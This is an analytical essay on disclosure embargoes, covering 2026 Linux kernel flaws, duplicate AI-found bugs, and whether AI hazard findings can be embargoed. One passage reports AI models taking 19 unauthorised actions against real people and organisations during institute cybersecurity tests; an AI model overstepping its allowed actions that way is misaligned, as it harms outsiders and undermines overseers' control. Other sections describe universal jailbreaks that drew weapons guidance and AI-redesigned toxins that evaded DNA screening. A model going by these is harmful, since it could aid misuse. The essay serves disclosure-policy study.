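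Smaller embargoes mostly end on schedule. Linux distributions share embargoed information on a private mailing list called linux-distros, and Openwall, the security project that runs it, publishes each embargo's start and end times. In January 2025 the developers of Git, a tool for managing code, held an embargo there for five days and published four minutes after the planned time. The developers of rsync, a file-copying program, kept six flaws secret for nearly as long and published an hour early. In 2026, according to Openwall, an embargo on a flaw in OpenStack, which is cloud software, lasted almost 12 days and ended within two minutes of its planned time. One on AppArmor, a Linux security feature, was extended from 3 March to 12 March because the patches had not reached Torvalds's kernel, and it slightly exceeded the list's 14-day limit.

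In such cases, one project writes the fix and the distributions pass it on. Like Heartbleed, they are good evidence that people can keep a secret for two weeks, but not that an embargo will hold while several manufacturers each prepare a different fix. Foreshadow, the only later case of that kind in the table, went better than Meltdown and Spectre mainly because Intel told people earlier and let them talk to each other. No written rule required Intel to do this. It had evidently learned something, and its change of conduct supports the view that the improvised effort of 2017 was to blame for the earlier problems.

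### Copy Fail and the warning nobody gave

The spring of 2026 is better evidence for the other side, because written rules were in place and people still learned too late. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel's encryption code, let an ordinary user change four bytes at a time in the system's in-memory copy of a file, even one the user could only read. By altering a program that runs with administrator rights, the user could take over the machine. According to Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit*, the flaw affected all the major distributions released since 2017. The security company Theori found it with an AI tool that scanned that part of the kernel in about an hour.

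Theori told the kernel's security team on 23 March, and a fix went into the public kernel on 1 April. At the end of April, Theori published a working exploit, a 732-byte script. Most distributions had not yet delivered the fix, and nobody had told linux-distros. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, complained publicly, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions* (2026) wondered how many shared hosting companies attackers had broken into. Kroah-Hartman answered, in a message quoted there, that the kernel's security team is not allowed to notify anyone ahead of time.

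The regular security team's rules explain how this could happen. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the team will hold back a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only so that others can test it and prepare its release. That period starts when a fix exists, while the period on linux-distros starts with the first message, even if nobody has a fix. A reporter who wrote to both at once could therefore run out of time on linux-distros while the kernel team was still working on a fix, so the kernel team asks reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted one.

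That is a sensible way to handle two disclosure timelines, but it relies on the finder to warn distributions when the kernel developers already have what they need. If the finder forgets or doesn't know to do this, no one else is responsible for it. James (2026) went on to ask, in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, what exactly Theori had told the kernel team. The answer affects who is to blame, because if the report made clear how easily the flaw could let an attacker take over a machine, the kernel developers knew that a public fix could expose a dangerous flaw while distributions had no idea of the fix's importance.

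The fix for Copy Fail had been public for four weeks, and the kernel team had given the flaw a CVE number and a severity score, but the distributions had no sign that it was urgent. A contributor to a list hosted by Openwall (2026) counted the flaws that the kernel team had scored on Saturday 25 April, four days before the exploit made the news. There were 168, with scores from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, and Copy Fail's 7.8 was near the bottom. The contributor called this "usual noise, with little signal in there". A distribution that installed every kernel fix at once would have been safe.

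In 2026 the distributions got no warning because of a gap between two written procedures, each of which made sense to the people who wrote it. Nobody seems to have decided to exclude them, whereas in 2017 the owners of the secret had chosen not to tell most distributors for months. Kernel developers who had complained of hearing late about Spectre could not, under their own rules, warn the people who depended on them.

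### How fast outsiders read a patch

A week after Copy Fail became public, a second Linux flaw showed how briefly an embargo can now hold once a fix is visible. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, had looked for similar bugs after reading about Copy Fail. He found two that together let an attacker take full control of most distributions, and reported them on 30 April. The pair became known as Dirty Frag, and the embargo was to last until 12 May.

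Kim followed a common Linux practice. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, an essay on jefftk.com, describes it as telling a closed list what a bug means for security while quietly fixing the code in the open. The essay says the embargo covers the knowledge that the bug is dangerous, since the fix itself is public. On 7 May someone who went by Trevor published an exploit for one of the two bugs. He told iTnews, in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, that "anyone can read code commits", that he had found the bug in one without using AI, and that he had never agreed to any embargo.

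Kim then published everything at the distribution maintainers' request. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026), distributions were still releasing patches on 8 May, and Microsoft had by then seen a small number of attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

Hansen's page-table patches were public for 64 days before the Meltdown and Spectre flaws were disclosed, while Dirty Frag stayed secret for a week after the first report. The two periods are hard to compare, because in 2017 nobody outside the embargo knew that such an attack was possible, whereas in May 2026 researchers had just learned from Copy Fail what to look for. Trevor did his reading unaided, so the case provides no evidence about AI. Still, tools that can search a kernel subsystem in an hour are probably at least as fast as a person at explaining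 a fix of a few lines.

One response is to hide more. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, wrote that he had predicted "the death of embargoes" and now leaves unneeded details out of his descriptions of code changes, then merges the fix and releases it. Yves-Alexis Perez replied that distributions then miss security fixes too, and Greg KH (2026) continued the exchange in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. I find Perez more persuasive. A bare description probably slows a distribution's overworked packager more than an attacker who checks every change, and Copy Fail had already shown the risk when the fix for a dangerous bug looks like any other.

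### Many finders at once

AI has had its clearest effect on independent discovery. In late April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects, began a discussion on Openwall's public list about how large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools, were affecting disclosure. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but the private process was "bursting at the seams" with reports. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find whatever an LLM had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret.

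Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, reasoning that anyone who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer. Clemens Lang said he was seeing several independent groups with LLMs report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that kernel developers were getting duplicate reports from different groups "just within a few days", before they could merge a fix.

Another developer, Greg Dahlman, argued for keeping embargoes, iTnews reported. He said a 14-day embargo is much shorter than the time it takes to train a new model, so a developer who discusses a secret flaw with an LLM is unlikely to reveal it to others through the model. This addresses the worry that models pass on what people tell them, but not the duplicates Lang and Kroah-Hartman describe, which come from people independently running similar tools on the same public code. Dahlman's stronger argument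 is that LLMs have made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to fix, so maintainers have more to repair and less time to do it.

Torvalds wanted to go further than Stanley. On 6 May he proposed "a rule that 'a "security" bug that is found by AI is public'" (Peisach, 2026, replied in *Documentation* two days later). On 17 May he announced that the documentation had changed and complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (quoted by Slashdot). The Linux kernel documentation now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists others facing similar floods of reports who seemed to agree, including the developers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses.

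Public reports made under this rule could help attackers. To limit harm, reporters must not publish a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, though they may mention that they have one. But the same document notes that AI tools can often write reproducers, so an attacker with such a tool may need only the description. On the other hand, if several people already know about the bug, some of them may intend harm, and a public report at least lets everyone work on the fix. Whether public reporting is worth the risk depends on how many people find the bug and how many of them keep quiet.

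Rough arithmetic helps here. Suppose that new finders turn up at an average rate of *r* a day, independently of each other, and that a fraction *f* of them publish or misuse the flaw instead of reporting it privately. The chance that someone does so within *T* days is

1 − exp(−*frT*).

The earlier estimate for Meltdown and Spectre was about 1.7 independent finders a year. Kroah-Hartman's "few days" suggests about one every three days. Nobody knows *f*, so the table assumes one finder in ten.

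| Length of the embargo | 1.7 finders a year | One finder every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.3% | 21% |
| 14 days | 0.7% | 37% |
| 90 days | 4% | 95% |
| 222 days | 10% | Nearly certain |

At the faster rate, an embargo becomes as risky as the whole Meltdown embargo in about three days, whatever the value of *f*, as long as it is the same in both cases. A smaller *f* would lower every figure in the table. If *f* were one finder in a hundred, the risk over 14 days at the faster rate would be about 5 per cent. The faster rate probably overstates the danger for most bugs, because maintainers notice bugs that several people report but cannot count those that only one person has found. Even so, for a bug that common tools can find, the kernel's limit of 7 days after a fix looks much easier to defend than Project Zero's 90 days.

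An embargo can also fail by accident, and how much that matters depends on who else has the bug. In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, through which the security company Trend Micro buys flaws from researchers, sent several reports to the Linux kernel's public mailing list. Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* treated this as a mistake. Kernel developers had received a report of one of the flaws from another source the week before. That flaw soon had a public exploit but no merged fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, and it was in code that the fix for Dirty Frag had missed. The other report suggests that the flaw would not have stayed secret for long anyway, but a few more days might have been enough to merge the patch.

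All of this evidence concerns software whose source code anyone can read. Chip makers keep their designs private, which gives tools much less to search, so a new flaw like Spectre would probably still have few finders at first. The chip makers would also still need months, because nobody can write and test microcode for several processor generations in a week. But letting any part of the fix be seen is now riskier for them. Under the hardware process, kernel developers keep every patch in a private repository until the embargo ends, so work like the page-table changes of 2017 would no longer happen in public. The developers would lose the open review that made the Meltdown fix so much better than the Spectre ones, and without their build farms they would have little to replace it.

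## Which AI hazard findings could be kept under an embargo

An AI hazard finding is a result that shows an AI system can help cause serious harm, or that a safeguard used by several developers fails. Some of these findings resemble Meltdown and Spectre, because several competing companies have to act before anyone is safe. Others have no fix to wait for. The record of the 2017 embargo helps distinguish the two kinds.

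### Five conditions, and how 2017 met them

An embargo is likely to do more good than harm if five things are true.

1. The owner knows who can act. In 2017 this was only partly true, because browser makers came in late and some operating-system projects never did.
2. Those people can do something useful before publication. This held, since the companies could prepare mitigations even without a repair.
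3. The secrecy has an end date. This also held, although the date moved.
4. The work does not give the secret away. This failed for Meltdown, and held for Spectre only at the expense of the patches.
5. Nobody else is likely to find it first. This failed, although the three other groups that found a flaw reported it privately.

Only two of the five conditions held in full, yet the secret lasted almost to its planned date, so an embargo can work even when one condition fails. Secrecy helps only if the finding's owner can reach people who can do something useful about it. The secret will probably not last as long if outsiders can see the work on a fix or others could find the same problem. The embargo has to leave time for the fix and end before the secret is likely to get out. This was barely possible for Meltdown and impossible for Spectre on Linux.

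### A jailbreak that works on several companies' models

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of prompting, that makes an AI model answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak does this across many kinds of harmful request. If one works on several developers' models, each developer has to fix its own, much as Intel, AMD and Arm did. But fixing a model early protects the public less than fixing a chip early, because attackers can switch to another model until every developer has fixed its own.

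Such findings have reached several developers before. In April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The version revised four days later included a statement from one developer, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its model's protection but did not report a fix.

Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported a universal jailbreak to every affected developer before writing about it publicly. He used official channels where they existed and informal ones elsewhere. Some developers fixed the jailbreak, but others kept releasing new models without fixing it.

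He and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, explain why this is so hard in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws or have no such programme. So although the companies that could act are few and publicly known, someone who finds a jailbreak may have no way to reach the people inside them.

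OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers every prompt and finding. Neither clearly lets a researcher warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Linux developers had the same problem in 2017. The agreements also have no end date, so researchers must stay silent indefinitely.

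One of Anthropic's own programmes, for jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from its Claude Fable 5 model, works differently. Researchers sign no NDA, may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the company set up the programme after the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over such a jailbreak. They may be right, but prompts that draw out weapons instructions also differ in that they can remain dangerous after one developer has fixed its model, because a variation may work on another developer's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, since they would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs while allowing researchers to publish a general account after the fix.

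How long an embargo should last depends on how long a fix takes, and for jailbreaks that is disputed. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, a jailbreak embargo would have to last longer than the secret could be kept.

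Fixing a flaw in an AI model reveals little about the flaw, because the developer changes its filters on its own servers and outsiders see only that a prompt has stopped working. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception because the developer cannot change the copies people already have.

The bigger problem is that other people can find the same weaknesses independently. One of the two authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If a hundred work, hiding one hardly slows a person who can search for the others. It does protect against people who only copy prompts they find online, and there are probably many more of them. This is a reason to tell all affected developers on the same day and publish a general account within weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention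 a few months as the older norm in cybersecurity, which seems long for a weakness that others can find so easily.

### Redesigned toxins that passed DNA screening

A study led by Microsoft is the best example so far of an embargo on an AI hazard finding. It concerned the software that screens orders at companies that make DNA. The software compares each order with known toxins and germs, and flags anything similar. But what a protein does depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into nearly the same shape. A toxin rewritten with a different sequence but nearly the same shape might still be toxic, and the software might not flag it.

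In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening would miss it. They generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer, and two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test them. Nearly all passed the screening. Ticong (2025), in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, put the share that evaded detection at up to 100 per cent. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the sequences went to four companies, perhaps because the team later tested four screening programs.

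### Who learned of it, and when

Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up the result in a report dated 27 October 2023. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. Horvitz also took it to the White House's science office, where an official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. US officials therefore learned of this flaw very early, unlike with Meltdown and Spectre in 2017.

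Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and organised the response like that of a computer emergency team. The group had to decide whom it could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, it reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, said of such people that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The 2017 rules for choosing recipients did not take this into account. Telling someone who is likely to find the problem independently sacrifices little secrecy and gives that person a reason to keep quiet. Under this rule, the chip makers would have brought Fogh and the Graz team into the embargo by the summer of 2017.

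| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft finds the weakness and tells two DNA suppliers and a few officials |
| One to two weeks later | The major screening programs have a first patch |
| About July 2024 | The team tells the DNA industry's consortium |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a preprint that withholds sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | Science publishes the study, with more of the details |

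The first patch dealt with ricin. To test it more widely, the team chose 62 toxins under export controls or similar restrictions and ten viral proteins. Science News, in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, puts the number of redesigned versions at roughly 76,000. The researchers used software to predict each version's shape and focused on those that looked realistic and close to the original, because these were the most likely to function.

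Before the patches, the programs varied widely in how many of these likely versions they flagged, and some flagged hardly any. The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that afterwards they caught 97 per cent on average. That figure excludes versions that the software judged unlikely to work.

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had patches within one or two weeks. Horvitz said in the same episode that in about July 2024 the team told DNA companies worldwide about the weakness and where to get the updated software. Both accounts can be true if the software makers had a fix within weeks but many of their customers learned why they needed it only months later. Microsoft elsewhere describes ten months of discreet work before the team distributed the patch globally. Thune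 and Walden complained in 2018 about the same gap between a patch being available and being installed. During those months, a supplier outside the first group may have been screening orders with software that others knew had the weakness.

The case easily met most of the conditions. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, many of them competitors, and had been developing common screening practices since about 2010. The people who could act were therefore easy to reach, though a company outside the consortium might not have been. The field is also small, with fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The suppliers' customers cannot read the screening software, so the patches did not reveal the flaw. The design tools were free and others could have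 repeated the work, but nobody is known to have published it first.

The embargo had no end date, as far as the participants' accounts show, and the team told the industry when it judged the patches ready. Wittmann said that they wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. If a finder had set a deadline, as Project Zero does, those decisions would probably have taken less time. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, a non-profit that works on safeguards for biotechnology, hoped that next time they would "do it faster".

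### How much the quiet was worth

It is uncertain how much harm the secrecy prevented, because Horvitz's team made none of the proteins and so did not know which would work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later laboratory test with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the patched software. The danger may have been smaller than it looked in 2023. Horvitz's team couldn't have known that, and it would have been reckless to make the weakness public and then wait for laboratory evidence.

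In the same paper they tested whether someone could evade the patched software by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four programs reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. US guidance from 2024 asked for screening down to 200 nucleotides, and the standard recommended from October 2026 is 50. But detection fell as the redesigned pieces differed more from the natural sequence, so the patch will become less effective as design tools improve. The researchers warned that better tools would defeat this kind of screening altogether. Integrated DNA Technologies concluded that suppliers must keep testing, and James Diggans of Twist wanted a study like this every six months.

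### Keeping the data back for good

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025) made the weakness public, but not all the data. When reviewers asked for sensitive details that Horvitz's group had left out, the group proposed what he calls "perpetual gatekeeping", and Science accepted it. Anyone can read the paper, but readers must apply to IBBIS for the withheld material.

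IBBIS and the team asked how much easier each item would make it to cause harm, compared with running the free tools oneself. They sorted the material into three tiers of increasing risk:

- the redesigned sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software had flagged;
- the computer code for the whole process.

Applicants need a reason for wanting the data, and either an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS rejects applicants, it tells them why and invites them to reply.

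The team put one part of its findings under an embargo and restricted another part indefinitely. The weakness had a fix, so the team could reveal it once the fix was out. The list of sequences that beat the old software stays useful to an attacker for as long as any supplier runs that software, or as a starting point for beating the new version, so no release date would be safe. The preprint had withheld more, and Alexanian said that a lot of information went back into the final paper after the group had compared the risks item by item.

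### Thousands of flaws found by one model

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. On 22 May *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and reports the flaws they find to its maintainers.

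An embargo on a single software flaw is ordinary coordinated disclosure. In one case, an AI model built an exploit for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL. The exploit would let an attacker forge certificates and so run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The wolfSSL project could fix the flaw by itself. Anthropic announced the flaw after the patch and kept its full technical analysis for later.

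The number of flaws makes an embargo difficult. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first public count to a security mailing list in May. Anthropic (2026) published the later figures on the dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
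| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that speed, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still without a patch in November, even if no more arrived. This somewhat overstates the problem, because fixes lag behind reports, and a maintainer may reject a report or fix a flaw without announcing it. But many more candidate flaws had not yet been reported. The models had produced 37,966 by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. No outside firm had reviewed the remaining 28,000 or so, and no maintainer had received them.

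Software flaws found by AI can be reported to known maintainers and fixed, but the maintainers lack the time. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to include a possible patch where it can and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. A slower pace eases the load on maintainers but leaves flaws unreported in Anthropic's files for longer. A thief who copied those files would have thousands of leads that no one else was working on.

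An end date, such as the 90-day window in Anthropic's policy, does not solve this. Even if every patch made by November had fixed a flaw reported before 22 May, at least 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Publishing all the real flaws among them on day 90 would have given attackers a list of unpatched flaws. Extending the window leaves the software's users unable to protect themselves, as small cloud hosts were in 2017.

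Others are also finding some of these flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records for the security company VulnCheck and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The records then listed 202 fixed flaws, so if the 18 were among them, someone else had found or fixed about one in eleven first. Finding such flaws also doesn't require Anthropic's most restricted model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. When maintainers of open-source software write a fix, anyone can read it, as the Dirty Frag embargo showed.

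A short embargo therefore suits each of these flaws, but an embargo works badly for the whole collection. The sensible course is to report the most dangerous flaws first and keep the rest private only while someone is working on them. That requires sound severity ratings. Among flaws that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3 per cent there. Maintainers who follow Claude's ratings will spend scarce time on the wrong bugs.

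### A capability that no patch removes

A developer may also find, when testing its own model, that the model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a weapon or break into well-defended computers. The developer can decline to release the model, filter its answers or limit who may use it. These measures don't remove the capability, and another company that trains a similar model will probably find the same one.

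The difference from a chip flaw appears if one asks what an owner gains by waiting. Let *H*(*t*) be the harm that publication would cause on day *t*, and *c* the daily cost of silence to people who could have used the information. The gain from waiting until day *T*, compared with publishing at once, is

*H*(0) − *H*(*T*) − *cT*.

For Meltdown, *H* fell steeply once the large cloud providers had patched their systems, so waiting was worthwhile. If no defence is on its way, *H* stays where it was and the expression is negative for every *T*, so there is no best day to publish. The owner has to choose between publishing now and restricting the information for as long as publishing it would do more harm than withholding it. Setting a date anyway would probably lead to repeated extensions, each of which seemed temporary.

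Project Glasswing is the nearest real case to an embargo on an AI hazard finding. Mythos Preview is skilled at finding software flaws, and patching one program does not reduce that capability. Anthropic announced the capability and restricted the model, whereas an embargo keeps the finding secret while the product stays on sale. Anthropic said the aim was to secure critical software before other increasingly capable models could be used against it. It has since offered its search tools on request to trusted security teams, it wrote when it expanded the programme, and it sells a scanning product built on its public models. The restriction will in effect end when another developer releases a model as good, but Anthropic cannot set that date and may not see it coming.

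In the DNA study, Wittmann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that screening software able to predict what a sequence does, instead of comparing it with known ones, was not ready for use. If a researcher found next year that a new design tool reliably made working toxins that present software could not recognise, the suppliers would be easy to reach but would have no fix to install. A short embargo could still give them time to work out whether stricter checks on customers might help. If such checks would not help, the researcher should restrict access to the method and say so openly, because nobody could honestly promise a release date.

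Some capabilities will become safer to disclose as defences improve. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once the most important software has been repaired, and better DNA screening would make a protein design tool safer to discuss. Whoever is responsible for a restriction should therefore review it at set times to check whether defences have improved. Setting a review date, unlike setting an end date for an embargo, does not commit them to publish.

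### The evidence the public would lose

One objection is that people outside the companies need this evidence. Legislators cannot judge rules for AI without knowing what the systems can do, and developers have a strong interest in what legislators believe. A developer may hide a bad result to protect a product, or exaggerate one because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Bruce Schneier made the second complaint about Glasswing in his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry instead that NDAs on jailbreaks hide the extent of misuse and how slowly developers respond.

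Alexanian's experience supports the objection. In January 2025 she spoke with scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design. They had read several papers about AI and biological weapons and found them unconvincing. The papers included little data, often for fear of helping an attacker. The Microsoft preprint persuaded the scientists because it included numbers. When nobody is allowed to describe a hazard, people can easily dismiss it, including those whose help its finders need.

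The public mostly needs a finding's conclusion and some assurance that it is true, and a developer can often provide both without revealing the method an attacker would need. The Science paper gives detection rates but leaves out the sequences. A developer could likewise publish what it tested, how the model scored against human experts and what it restricted as a result, and show the prompts and answers only to outside examiners.

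For each software flaw on its dashboard, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. The same method would work for other findings. Nobody can work back from the code to the description, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. A match proves that the finding existed by the day the code appeared, but not that it was correct. Garrity noted that Anthropic had updated the list only in two large batches, so its dates are not very informative.

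Garrity's check is some evidence for the reply. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed list had 202. He could point this out because Anthropic had published both, though he couldn't say which was right. Aggregate figures let outsiders notice an inconsistency, but somebody with access to the underlying records has to resolve it, and a company that picks its own examiners may pick friendly ones. IBBIS's process is stronger here because a separate organisation holds the data and gives reasons for refusing.

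The reply fails when the conclusion is itself the hazard. An announcement that a model can do something dangerous may convince a rival or a criminal that the search is worth the money, as other people's patches convinced the Graz team that Meltdown was worth looking for. Experts disagreed about this throughout the DNA study. Some told Alexanian never to share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, and others told her that nobody could build defences without it. The second group has the better argument for broad statements, such as that a model is good at finding software flaws, because competitors are already trying to do the same and defenders need the warning. But if a statement describes a specific, unexpected route to a weapon, even the headline may have to stay within a small group, and someone must keep deciding who belongs to that group for as long as the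 restriction lasts.

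## Who would be told of an AI hazard finding

In 2017 each chip maker chose whom to tell from its own contacts. An AI developer that found a hazard at the end of 2026 could report it through several standing channels, some run by companies and some by governments. Their memberships overlap a good deal, and an organisation outside one is usually outside the others.

### What the largest developers tell each other

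The channel most like an industry embargo belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the largest AI developers. In March 2025 all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to tamper with a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to make weapons.

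Sharing is voluntary, and the members have limited what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak from a rival may use it to test its own safeguards or to produce training data that closes the same gap in its own model. These limits remove one reason for silence, which is that a competitor can use a detailed account of a model's weakness for purposes other than safety or security.

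A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether or how members enforce it. It's also unclear from the Forum's public documents whether a member may warn a non-member and who decides when a shared finding can be published. Linux developers wanted written answers to much the same questions after Meltdown.

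Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that since the agreement, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. It gives no counts or dates and describes no particular fix, so nobody can check its claims the way Garrity checked Anthropic's dashboard.

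In the most specific reported use, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were by April 2026 sharing ways to detect Chinese firms distilling their models, according to a consultancy's page, *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which cheaply copies some of its abilities. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That danger is real, but the copies also cost the Forum's members sales. The case shows that rivals will share information against a common competitor, but it is weaker evidence that they would share a finding that embarrassed one of them.

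The Forum also reaches only AI developers. Microsoft is a member, but it would have gained little by reporting the DNA-screening weakness there, because the companies that had to install the patch sell DNA.

### What governments would hear

In the United States the obvious recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Meserole testified that many leading developers already have voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a CAISI-led group on AI's national security risks, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the NSA. If a company tells CAISI about a finding, the NSA, which exploits flaws, may therefore hear of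 it too. The chip makers faced the same difficulty with the Department of Homeland Security.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests developers' models and publishes some of what it finds. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the institute had counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies presumably disliked the announcement, so the institute evidently has some freedom to publish against a developer's interest. But these results came from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. They don't show whether it would publish something a developer had told it in confidence.

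Since August 2026 the White House has also had a voluntary framework under which developers can submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous capability up to a month ahead, whereas in 2018 US-CERT learned of the chip flaws on the day they were published. Nolan reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the public doesn't know which models those are or which "trusted partners" get early access to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

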